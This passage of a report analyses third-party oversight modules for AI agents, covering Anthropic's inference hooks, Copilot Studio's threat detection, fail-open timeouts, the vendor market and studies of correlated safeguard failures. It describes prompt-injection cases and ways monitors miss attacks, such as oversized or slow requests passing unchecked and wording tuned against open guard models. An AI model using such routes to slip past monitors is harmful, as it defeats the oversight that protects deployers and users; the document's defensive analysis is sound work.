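These settings make it easier to introduce a new module without disrupting work, but they also let a company keep a vendor for years while giving it very little power. In the extreme case, the server allows everything, which Anthropic suggests as a way to archive conversations. That is a legitimate use, but an auditor who asked only whether the company had connected an outside server could not tell this server from one that actually checks requests. The auditor would also need to know the settings and the share of requests that received an enforceable verdict.

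### A blind copy in Copilot Studio

Microsoft launched external threat detection as a preview in September 2025, under the slogan "bring your own protection". A customer can connect Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or one it has built. Copilot Studio calls the module only when an agent is about to use a tool.

In Microsoft's sample exchange for developers, a user asks an agent to email a customer called John Doe. The agent has looked up his address but also plans to blind-copy an attacker.

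1. Copilot Studio pauses before sending the email and contacts the vendor's server, using an access token to prove who is calling. The documented interface has no signature over the message itself, so it relies on the encrypted connection to prevent tampering.
2. The message contains the user's request, the recent conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. It also includes the email tool's definition, both addresses and the agent's explanation of why it chose the tool.
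3. The server finds the suspicious address and replies with `blockAction` set to true and a reason.
4. The agent stops and tells the user that it has blocked the message.

Copilot Studio gives the vendor more information about the tool call than inference hooks do, including the tool's definition and some of the agent's reasoning. But the vendor can't intervene when a tool returns a planted instruction. It has to wait until the agent tries to use another tool, and if the agent answers in text instead, the vendor can't check the answer.

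Copilot Studio also skips the check for what Microsoft calls classic agents, which don't use a generative model to choose their next step. Customers can't choose which data to share with the vendor, and Microsoft warns that a vendor may store it outside the customer's region.

The vendor has one second to answer. Microsoft's own product has the same limit, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), so outside vendors compete on equal terms as far as response time is concerned.

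If the vendor returns an error or takes too long, the agent continues by default, but an administrator can choose to block instead. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about timeouts. The setup guide offers the block option for late answers, but according to a note on the same page, the tool runs anyway after one second. The developer guide also treats a late answer as "allow". Pangea, a security vendor whose product connects to Copilot Studio, tells customers that the administrator's setting applies. Perhaps the notes are older than the setting. A company that has chosen to block could test this by connecting a server that waits two seconds before answering.

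| | Inference hooks | Copilot Studio |
|---|---|---|
| When the host calls the vendor | Before each model call and, by default, before tool calls | Before each tool call |
| Possible verdicts | Allow or deny | Allow or block |
| Time limit | 5 seconds by default, 10 at most | 1 second |
| If the vendor fails | Allows by default, can block | Allows by default, can block, but the guides conflict on timeouts |
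| What the vendor receives | Visible conversation, tool calls and results, text from attachments | User's request, recent conversation, earlier tool results, tool definition and inputs, agent's reasoning |
| Main gaps | Final responses, system prompts, tool definitions, images, some built-in tools | Classic agents, text answers, tool results until the next tool call |
| Where settings apply | Whole organisation, with exceptions by role | Each environment or group of environments |

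Some vendors work with both Anthropic's inference hooks and Copilot Studio's external threat detection. Anthropic's announcement lists Palo Alto Networks, whose release notes, *April 2026* (2026), describe a product that does the same job for Copilot Studio. Such a vendor has to write two integrations. A common schema such as Microsoft's Agent Control Specification could save it some of that work, but the hosts would still have different time limits and gaps.

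### Rules that the interface cannot carry out

Copilot Studio can only allow or block a whole tool call. Pangea explains that any rule in its product that would change the text therefore works in "report-only mode" there. For example, an administrator might have a rule that removes social security numbers from outgoing text. A host that accepts changes would send an email without the number, but Copilot Studio sends it unchanged and the administrator gets a report.

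Pangea could have turned the rule into a block, which would have protected the number but stopped the email. It chose to let the work continue. Either choice is defensible, but an administrator who moves a policy from one host to another might reasonably expect a redaction rule to keep the number private in both. Inference hooks also lack redaction, so vendors face the same choice there. Levi gives the example of a 40-page attachment in which one paragraph breaks a rule. The company can only block the entire request or let the paragraph through.

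Vendors can also fail to use the data a host provides. Microsoft sends the results of earlier tool calls, but Pangea's connector doesn't scan them. In the order-history example, the planted instruction would reach Pangea's server, but the connector wouldn't scan it. The module could still flag the email itself.

In other cases the vendor has a capability that the host never uses. Cisco's AI Defense inspects both prompts and responses, but when Cisco connected it to inference hooks during the beta, it could enforce rules only on what went into the model. Anthropic has since extended the hooks to tool calls, but customers still can't use AI Defense through them to check Claude's final answers.

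### Why a better module can protect less

For a host that fails open, a late verdict has the same effect as an outage. If the module gives no verdict on a share t of harmful actions, and misses a share m of those it does judge, the total share that gets through is

total miss rate = t + (1 − t)·m

One hypothetical module uses a large language model to reason about each action. It misses 5% of the harmful actions it judges, and finishes 99% of its checks within five seconds but only 60% within one. A second hypothetical module, a fast classifier, always finishes in time but misses 20% of harmful actions.

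| | Missed with a 5-second limit | Missed with a 1-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Careful module | 6% | 43% |
| Fast classifier | 20% | 20% |

The careful module is far better under Anthropic's default time limit but far worse under Microsoft's. It loses its advantage once it is late for more than about 16% of harmful actions. A published accuracy score won't reflect this unless the test enforced the host's time limit. If the host failed closed at one second, the careful module would miss only 3% of harmful actions, but it would also block 40% of harmless actions for being slow.

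The calculation generously assumes that delays are equally likely for all harmful actions. Long conversations generally take longer to check, and an attacker may be able to make a conversation long. Large conversations can also cause failures. Anthropic sends conversations in full, in practice up to about 10 megabytes, but the common web server nginx rejects anything over 1 megabyte by default. Anthropic treats the rejection as a vendor failure, so a host that fails open lets the request through. Levi points out that the conversations with the largest attachments therefore go uninspected.

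Advice on the time limit varies. MintMCP, another vendor, tells customers to start with the maximum of ten seconds. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic, recommends basing the limit on the time within which 99% of checks finish, because an average hides the slow ones. Anthropic recommends the lowest limit the server can reliably meet.

Users also benefit from short time limits. With inference hooks, a task with twenty tool calls made one at a time needs 41 verdicts: 21 before model calls and 20 before tools run. At one second each, the verdicts add 41 seconds to the task, and at a tenth of a second each, they add about four. Staff notice delays, as they do wrongful blocks, so delays can also lead organizations to choose the weakest option.

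### The case for failing open

Both companies had good reason to let work continue by default. A vendor whose service is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the host fails closed, an outage during working hours stops everyone at the company who depends on the agent. Levi describes a security server in this position as a single point of failure for every Claude user in the company. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which crashed millions of Windows computers, showed how widely a single security vendor's mistake can disrupt work.

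Failing open may also reduce safety only slightly. Anthropic reports that customers mostly use the hooks to catch confidential data, and much of that risk comes from staff accidentally pasting in the wrong thing. These accidents are unrelated to outages, so if the vendor is down for 0.1% of the year, roughly 0.1% of accidental leaks will happen then. Other protections, including Copilot Studio's built-in defences against prompt injection, keep working during an outage. A company that fears an outage may also decide not to connect a module at all, which would be worse than connecting one that fails open.

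This argument is much weaker when an attacker can cause the failure or when the action is hard to undo. Failing open seems reasonable for an agent that summarises documents and unwise for one that sends payments. Copilot Studio lets a company treat the two differently by putting them in separate environments. Inference hooks have one failure setting for the whole organisation, so the company has to accept the same risk for both or restrict one of them by other means.

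### Several vendors on one agent

Cursor makes a coding agent whose hooks, like Claude Code's, run programs on the developer's computer at points such as before a shell command or after a file edit. Among the hook partners Cursor announced in December 2025, Endor Labs checks software packages for malware before the agent installs them, Semgrep scans the code the agent writes for vulnerabilities, Snyk looks for prompt injection and dangerous tool calls, and MintMCP oversees agents' connections to outside tools.

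An agent that uses all of these vendors is checked for more kinds of risk than an agent that uses one. This differs from stacking because the vendors mostly check different things. If Endor Labs misses a malicious package, a scan of the agent's own code probably won't find it. A developer with several vendors may therefore still have only one check against each problem. The formula for joint misses applies only where two vendors' checks overlap.

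Inference hooks accept one server address for the whole organisation, but a customer can still use several vendors through a gateway. Under TrueFoundry's instructions, the customer enters the gateway's address as the security server. The gateway then runs the customer's guardrails and returns a single verdict to Anthropic.

The gateway has to produce that verdict within the time limit, and how it does so affects how many harmful actions get through. Suppose it runs the careful module and the fast classifier in parallel with a one-second limit, and denies a request if either flags it. Suppose also that their errors are independent and the host fails open. If the gateway waits for both modules before it replies, it is late 40% of the time, and 40.6% of harmful actions get through, twice as many as with the fast classifier alone. If it instead replies just before the limit with whatever verdicts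 it has, 8.6% get through.

A company can also use a gateway to work around some of the host's limitations. Anthropic allows only a single address, but the gateway could run a new vendor in its own version of shadow mode while the old one keeps enforcing. If both modules judge every request, the company can use the gateway's logs to measure how often they disagree. If a vendor goes down, the gateway can deny payments while allowing searches, provided the gateway itself is still running.

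## The market for agent oversight products in 2026

Running several oversight modules on one agent helps only if the market offers modules that differ. Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 tools for securing AI agents on 20 November 2026.

Of the 102 products, 45 are not oversight modules. Sixteen attack agents to find weaknesses, sixteen manage agents' identities and permissions, and thirteen record what agents have done. The other 57 are 17 guardrails, 17 gateways and scanners for MCP tools, and 23 platforms that monitor agents as they run. Fewer than 57 can give a verdict on an action, because some only scan tools or take an inventory.

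The directory checks each listing against the vendor's website or another public source. This shows that a product exists and what its vendor promises, but not how well it works. The directory's listings still carry the label "Lab: pending".

### Who sells and who buys

The Agent Security Index directory marks 28 of the 102 tools as acquired or owned by a parent company. Large companies own more than 28, because many products they sell under their own names don't have this label. Of the 17 products in the directory's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* category, six have the label, and another eight belong to Akamai, Amazon, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The remaining three are Lasso Security, NeuralTrust and Vigil. Nobody has updated Vigil's code since January 2024.

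Security companies bought several of the best-known start-ups within a few months of 2025, and the buying has continued:

| Buyer | Company bought | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | bought October 2024 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | completed July 2025 |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | signed August 2025, since completed |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | completed September 2025 |
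| Check Point | Lakera | agreed September 2025, since completed |
| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | completed 2026 |
| Harvey | Guardrails AI | announced September 2026 |
| Vanta | Pillar Security | signed November 2026, not yet closed |

Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced its Protect AI deal on its own site, and Check Point did the same for its Lakera deal. The dates for the Cisco and SentinelOne deals come from *13 Best Generative AI Security Tools I Compared for 2026* (2026), a buying guide from the software company Superblocks.

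Acquisitions can reduce the number of distinct products. By October 2025, Palo Alto Networks had built Protect AI's technology into its own platform, Prisma AIRS. Protect AI's open-source scanner, LLM Guard, stopped receiving updates in July 2026. But new vendors keep entering the market. AIR Security, which vets the plugins and tools that agents use, launched with $50 million in funding (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

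The buyers are mostly companies that run agents, and the security team usually influences the purchase. A few products have public prices. Ultra Security charges $1 per 1,000 agent actions after a free allowance, and Knostic charges teams $15 per user per month. More than half of the 23 platforms in Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026* publish no price, so buyers have to talk to a salesperson before they can compare prices.

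Some sellers are third parties to some agents but not to others. Google's Model Armor is an outside check on an agent that runs on Anthropic's model in Amazon's cloud, but not on an agent that Google provides. Once Harvey, which makes AI for law firms, owns Guardrails AI, that product will no longer be an outside check on Harvey's agents. Vanta sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits, so after the Vanta deal a customer could get its oversight module and its audit paperwork from the same firm.

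### Several brands, one base model

Two modules with different owners can still share most of their technology. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so guard-model developers usually tune an existing model on examples of safe and unsafe text.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tested nine ready-made guard models, all from three families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Including other well-known guard models brings the total to seven brands on five base families. NVIDIA tuned its content-safety model from Llama, and the Allen Institute for AI tuned WildGuard from Mistral. Meta's Prompt Guard and Protect AI's injection detector both started from DeBERTa, a small Microsoft model for classifying text. Commercial vendors often don't disclose which base model they use, so outsiders can't do the same count for the whole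 market.

Oversight products tuned from the same base model can share blind spots because tuning changes relatively little. The base model has already learned how to split text into pieces and what those pieces mean. If its training data included very little Zulu, or little text in some unusual encoding, it may barely be able to interpret an instruction written that way. Two vendors can tune it on different examples, but if neither set includes such instructions, both products will probably miss them. An attacker can also download an open base model, search for wording that gets past a guard tuned from it, and try the same wording on commercial products.

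Vendors can also share blind spots because several public collections of unsafe text are widely used as training data. But two products with the same base may differ in their rules, the data they receive and how they combine classifiers. Brand names are therefore a poor guide to how independent two modules are, and a buyer has to measure their independence, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did for safeguards.

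### Why good modules may not sell

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

The argument carries over to oversight modules. Suppose the cost of supplying a module to one customer ranges evenly from nothing to $100,000 a year, and better modules cost more. Suppose also that each module is worth one and a half times its cost to the customer. If customers could judge quality, every module would sell. If they can't, this happens:

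1. The average module costs $50,000 to supply and is worth $75,000. Customers will therefore pay at most $75,000 for a module they can't judge.
2. Vendors whose modules cost more than $75,000 to supply leave the market. They are the ones with the best modules.
3. The average remaining module costs $37,500 and is worth $56,250, so customers lower their offer to that.
4. More of the better vendors leave, and customers lower their offer again. Each round cuts the price by a quarter. After ten rounds customers will pay less than $6,000, and only very poor modules are left.

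The market would not collapse if modules were worth at least twice as much to customers as they cost vendors to produce, because customers would then pay enough for a module of unknown quality to keep even the best vendor in business.

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore applied the argument to software in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). Buyers have no reason to trust a vendor's claims about security, so they won't pay extra for it, and vendors have little reason to invest in it. In *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007), Bruce Schneier gave the example of a USB stick that supposedly destroyed its data after too many wrong passwords. Reviewers got past the protection easily, but an ordinary customer comparing the stick with a more secure one would have noticed only the features and the price.

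Akerlof's conditions only partly hold for oversight modules. Buyers do have trouble judging miss rates. NSS Labs (2026), a company that tests security products, said in March that nobody had yet independently validated AI guardrails through standardised testing. Vendors' own figures don't help much, because they are all high. Lakera, for example, claimed a detection rate above 98%, according to CyberScoop.

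Sellers may not know the quality of their own products. Anderson and Moore noted that a software vendor often doesn't know how secure its software is, and an oversight vendor can't know how well its module will handle attacks that nobody has invented yet. A vendor that doesn't know it has the best module has no reason to leave the market, but it also can't convincingly charge more for quality.

More accurate modules may not always cost more. In Mo and colleagues' tests, the largest version of Google's ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, was less accurate than the 2-billion-parameter version, which is much cheaper to run.

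Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A guarantee is hard to enforce if nobody notices that the module missed an attack. The acquisitions may make brand names a better remedy, since Check Point has more of a reputation to lose than a start-up. But a company that already buys its firewall from Check Point may take the module that comes with it and never compare it with others.

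Buyers can still compare products on price, speed and wrongful blocks, so the market is more likely to become distorted than to collapse, with vendors competing on those measures and neglecting miss rates. Lasso Security, for instance, advertises decisions in under five milliseconds on ordinary processors.

### What a buyer can learn from a trial

In shadow mode, a company can compare two modules' wrongful blocks quite precisely, because harmless actions are plentiful. If one module wrongly flags 2% of 100,000 harmless actions and the other 3%, the company will find 2,000 false alarms from the first and 3,000 from the second.

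A deployer learns little about missed attacks from the same trial, because there may be only a handful of real attacks in a month and a module's log doesn't mark the ones it missed. If both modules run on the same traffic, staff can review every action that only one of them flagged, and may find attacks that the other let through. They still won't find the attacks that both missed. A deployer may therefore use a poor module for years without finding out.

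Planting attacks is a better way for a company to compare modules. A hundred staged attacks are enough to tell a module that misses 10% of attacks from one that misses 30%, but not from one that misses 12%. The company needs people who can write realistic attacks, and some of the attacks should be new, because vendors may have trained their modules on public collections. A bank can probably manage this, but a small firm with one support agent will probably have to rely on other people's tests.

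### GuardZoo

GuardZoo, Mo and colleagues' benchmark, shows the uses and limits of those tests. It combines 32,460 samples from nine existing datasets and sorts the unsafe ones into 15 categories, including hate speech, cyberattacks and breaches of an agent's rules. Three language models from different companies labelled every sample. The researchers kept the label when all three agreed, and people decided the other 12,327 cases.

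About 62% of the labels therefore rest on agreement among language models, which tend to make similar mistakes. If all three models wrongly labeled an attack safe, a guard model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

Used as they came, the nine guard models correctly sorted between 45% and 77% of samples into safe and unsafe. After the researchers trained eight of them on part of GuardZoo, accuracy rose to between 87% and 89%. The researchers then tested some of the trained models on two datasets they had held back. The table also gives F1, a score that is high only when a model finds most of the unsafe samples and raises few false alarms:

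| Trained guard model | Accuracy, familiar data | F1, familiar data | Accuracy, unfamiliar data | F1, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0% | 91.3 | 81.5% | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2% | 90.5 | 84.8% | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 88.6% | 90.9 | 83.9% | 65.6 |

On familiar data a buyer would find almost nothing to choose between them. On unfamiliar data, Qwen3Guard is still right 81.5% of the time, which sounds respectable until one works out what it caught. If e is the share of all samples that a model gets wrong, the share that it correctly flags as unsafe is

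t = e·F1 / (2(1 − F1))

with F1 written as a fraction. This gives 5.4% for Qwen3Guard and 15.4% for ShieldGemma. At least 15.4% of the samples must then be unsafe, so Qwen3Guard caught at most 35% of them. Its accuracy stayed high because most of the samples were harmless.

A smaller Qwen3Guard also did badly on the unfamiliar data, but the researchers' own system, RouteGuard, scored 66.3 using Qwen models. RouteGuard has a router that sends each conversation to one or more small specialist models. Results clearly depend on how a developer uses a base model, not only on the model family.

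The results also vary by type of risk. These F1 scores compare specialists of 0.6 billion parameters with general guard models that cover everything:

| Type of risk | Small specialist | General model, same size | General model, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
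| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

On agent safety, a small specialist model outscored a general model more than ten times its size by 11 points. This is encouraging for deployers who combine modules, and it suggests that average scores are a poor basis for choosing a module. The evidence on agents is thin, though, because only about 8% of GuardZoo's samples come from agent datasets. The researchers also tested no commercial products.

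### Independent product tests

Commercial products have begun to undergo outside testing. F5 (2026) reports that its AI Guardrails product blocked 98.36% of 19,679 malicious inputs in a test by the laboratory SecureIQLab, and 98.68% of attacks that try to make an agent misuse its tools.

F5's announcement gives no rate of wrongful blocks for the product, and a module that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The announcement also describes a second SecureIQLab test, in which the guardrails worked together with F5's web firewall and blocked 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% in the first test. The miss rate was thus about seven times higher in the second test, although the laboratory and product were the same. The second test does show that the guardrails add protection, since the web firewall alone stopped only 19% of attacks on language models and the two together stopped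 97%.

SecureIQLab has also planned a comparison at its own expense. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products under consideration, including those from Check Point, Google and Palo Alto Networks, and sets publication for 20 July 2026. Vendors can't withdraw just because they dislike their results. The plan includes tests for false alarms, and a product that logs an attack without stopping it gets only a quarter of the marks. But the comparison excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP, so it mostly covers products that check a language model's inputs and outputs.

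Such comparisons can reveal large differences. When SecureIQLab tested cloud firewalls from 12 vendors, the best and worst security scores were 62 points apart. Customers were still buying the low-scoring firewalls, even though cloud firewalls are older and better understood than oversight modules.

NSS Labs published a test method in April 2026 that covers agents' use of tools. According to NSS Labs, vendors don't see all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test. The laboratory tests each product only on the features its vendor advertises, so buyers will need to check what it left out. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an earlier NSS Labs paper on guardrail testing. All three companies sell guardrails, which is a reason for some caution, but a vendor with a good module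 has a legitimate interest in tests that let buyers recognise it.

The most useful rules so far come from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body of security vendors and testers, which adopted guidelines for testing agent security products on 2 September 2026, according to AMTSO's *Documents*. The June draft, AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), deals with a problem peculiar to agents, which is that the model may refuse an attack by itself. Suppose a tester launches 100 attacks, the model refuses 80, and the module stops 10 of the other 20. A careless test would report 90% protection, although the module stopped only half of the attacks that the model didn't refuse.

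Under the draft, testers should count an attack only if it succeeds when the module is off. They should report false alarms and the model's refusals each separately, and repeat tests whose results vary from run to run. A module that raises an alarm after the data has left gets credit for detection but not for prevention.

No public head-to-head test of agent oversight modules under rules like these seems to exist yet. For now, a buyer with its own attack team can tell a very bad module from a good one, at least for the attacks the team thinks to try, but most other buyers can't.

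### What public standards bodies are doing

The US standards agency, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, lists three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for public comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned meetings about what keeps particular industries from adopting agents.

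This could improve oversight modules, though none of it tests them. A standard way to show who authorised an action would give a module information it often lacks today.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have issued joint guidance on adopting agents. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes it as practical advice for organisations that build and run agents, including to keep people involved in decisions. It doesn't rate products.

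In September 2026 a laboratory of the China Electronics Standardization Institute released the first results of its official test for "AI firewalls", and a Huawei product passed, according to 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026). The product appears to be a network firewall that uses AI to recognise malicious traffic, not a tool for checking an agent's actions. The article reports the pass but no detection rate, so a buyer couldn't use it to choose between two products that had both passed.

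## Seven layered safeguards measured for shared failures

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed published a test of whether safeguards that work in different ways also miss different attacks. Security researchers routinely recommend stacking such safeguards, but, according to the paper, nobody had measured whether any two of them fail on different inputs.

The researchers tested seven safeguards on two small open models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. An automated attacker tried many versions of each request and adapted to the safeguard it faced. The researchers ran the whole attack three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard, then repeated the experiment with a second automated attacker that worked differently and made about a thirtieth as many tries.

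These are the shares of attempts on Vicuna that produced a harmful answer:

| Safeguard | How it works | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | A separate model classifies the request and the answer | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation vote | Sends slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of answers | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the chat model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
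| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the chat model's internal activity | 73% | 21% |
| Odd-text check | Blocks prompts containing unusual text | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same as the other probe at an earlier stage of processing | 75% | 21% |
| Safety reminder | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the first attacker. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

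The second attacker changed the ranking. It got 19% of its attempts past the guard despite far fewer tries, and the safety reminder went from useless to the best of the seven. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of attempts still failed against the guard. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard may have added very little. The comparison is rough because the attacker searched separately in each case. A buyer who had tested only with the first attacker would have kept the guard and dropped the reminder.

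### Three questions that sound alike

"Do these two safeguards fail together?" can mean three things:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using a different wording for each?
- Do both safeguards miss the same wording?
- How much gets through when the attacker faces the whole stack?

Two safeguards can fail on the same request without failing on the same wording of it. For example, an attacker who wants instructions for making a weapon might get one wording past the guard model and another past the likelihood filter. If each safeguard would catch the wording that got past the other, a stack of the two blocks both wordings.

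Knowing which wordings both safeguards miss isn't enough to predict how well the stack will perform. An attacker facing the stack will look for new wordings that pass every safeguard, and may or may not find them. Safeguards in a stack can also change one another's inputs, so the formula for joint misses applies only to the wordings both safeguards miss, not to the stack's overall performance.

The questions are easy to confuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that an earlier version of their paper measured vulnerability on the same requests but described it as failure on the same inputs.

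### The same requests

For each pair of safeguards, the researchers calculated the correlation r between the lists of requests each one let through. Among the six safeguards other than the guard, r ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like a lot of shared weakness.

They then ran the attack repeatedly with no safeguard and compared the runs with one another. The average r was 0.62, which served as the baseline. Two runs tend to succeed on the same requests because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Five of the fifteen pairs of safeguards exceeded the baseline by at most 0.03, and the three estimates behind it ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so no pair stood out from the baseline.

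The difficulty of the requests explains most of the association. When the researchers controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average r among these pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17. The safeguards were not independent, but the experiment gives no reason to attribute this to a blind spot shared by particular mechanisms.

Pairs that included the guard had an r between 0.01 and 0.11, mostly because the guard failed only nine times in 300 attempts, which left little to correlate. The low values are therefore weak evidence of the diversity a buyer wants. This kind of measurement works better on weak safeguards than on the strong ones buyers would most like to know about.

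### The same wordings

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the safeguards on identical inputs by giving each one the 800 final prompts from one round of attacks. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their misses had an r of exactly 1 with each other and with the unprotected model. The odd-text check blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard 786.

An r of 1 here means that neither module did anything, although it would normally suggest that the two share a blind spot. A deployer comparing modules should therefore also run the agent with no module, to see which ones change the outcome.

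The Llama 2 results can mislead in the opposite way, by making the middle-layer probe look more useful than it was. The probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost all of those would have failed without it. AMTSO's draft testing rules would leave those prompts out of the count.

### The assembled stack

A deployer without the means to attack a whole stack might test each safeguard separately and assume that the stack will let through only the requests that beat every one of them. For Vicuna, that prediction was too optimistic wherever there was enough data to check it:

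| Stack | Best safeguard alone | Predicted for the stack | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Odd-text check and perturbation vote | 65% | 59% | 66% |

Multiplying the six weaker safeguards' rates would have predicted 14%, partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals. The six together beat the best of them by seven points, but none of the four pairs the researchers attacked did better than its stronger member.

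The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts, compared with 9 for the guard alone. That difference could easily be chance, but adding the other six safeguards greatly increased refusals of harmless requests. When the researchers sent 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, Vicuna refused 8% of them unprotected and 26% with the guard. The full stack refused 83%, more than the 60% that at least one safeguard refused on its own.

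The stack refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused when tested alone. The safety reminder changes what the model reads, the perturbation vote changes which answer comes back, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. This could not happen if the safeguards judged the same inputs in parallel. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, taken from a benchmark of wrongful refusals. It would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests, since both sets are much harder than everyday questions.

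Llama 2 refuses far more readily. Its full stack blocked every attack, but it also refused every harmless request in both sets. Without the guard, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, more than the predicted 1.3% and the 5.3% for the best single safeguard.

### How far this carries over to products

The experiment shows that safeguards with different mechanisms can still share failures, and that a stack of seven can depend almost entirely on one of them. The ranking of safeguards can also change with the attacker. These are good reasons to test a stack as a whole and against more than one kind of attack.

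The numbers themselves shouldn't be applied to oversight products. Both chat models are three years old and tiny by current standards, and none of the safeguards was a commercial product. The attacks were single harmful requests to a chatbot, with no tools and no instructions planted in documents. Some of the safeguards also couldn't run as third-party modules on many hosts. For instance, the two probes need the model's internal activity, which Anthropic's inference hooks do not send to vendors.

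The labels are a smaller concern. An automated grader labelled which answers were harmful, and it sometimes gave the same answer different labels. One of the researchers relabelled the hardest cases by hand, and the conclusion about pairs stayed the same.

### Rules and language models checking agent actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran a test closer to what an oversight module does. The test compared a set of 174 fixed rules and four general-purpose language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

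Two of the judges each missed about 10.5% of the harmful actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, almost exactly the share expected from independent errors.

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers. If layers with a typical miss rate g jointly miss a share P of harmful actions, the stack is worth

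number of layers = ln P / ln g

For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. Rules plus one judge came to about two layers. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. OpenAI's judge and one from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, together counted as 1.26 layers.

This result favors mixed mechanisms more than the seven-safeguard experiment did, but nobody was trying to get past these checks. An attacker who knows a fixed set of rules can look for an action that none of them covers. The rules also came from the same project as all three sets of actions, and they missed 53% of the harmful actions in the set furthest from what they were written for. On risky shell commands collected by another team, the failures of rules and judges overlapped much more, though still less than the judges' failures overlapped with one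 another.

Improving one module's score may not improve the whole stack. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but the stack of rules and judges caught nothing new, because the judges already caught the actions that the new rules did. A vendor could truthfully advertise such an upgrade even though it wouldn't help a customer who already runs those judges.

Results also depended on how Yang counted escalations, or requests for human review. OpenAI's judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if escalations counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification requires the host to block an escalated action when nobody is available to review it, so the lower figure would apply. The higher figure would apply to a host that treated escalations only as warnings.

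### Different developers, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covered more than 350 models, suggests that choosing modules that run on different companies' models makes their failures only slightly more independent. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. Sharing a developer raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about seven percentage points on that leaderboard and by only two on a second.

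The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each of which interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If the employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were no doubt weak candidates whom any sensible ranking would reject. Still, the result gives reason to doubt the argument that a market with many vendors won't fail all at once.

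*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that language models grading answers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. It is a correlation from academic questions, but it gives a deployer some reason to avoid a module built on the same model as the agent it checks.

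More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. The average correlation (r) between their errors was 0.56 on a general dataset and 0.60 on a safety dataset. On the general dataset, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Google's Gemini models.

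Nobody has established what causes the correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and similar architectures. Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of preference training on three small models and found that it slightly reduced the correlation, so this kind of training alone probably doesn't explain it.

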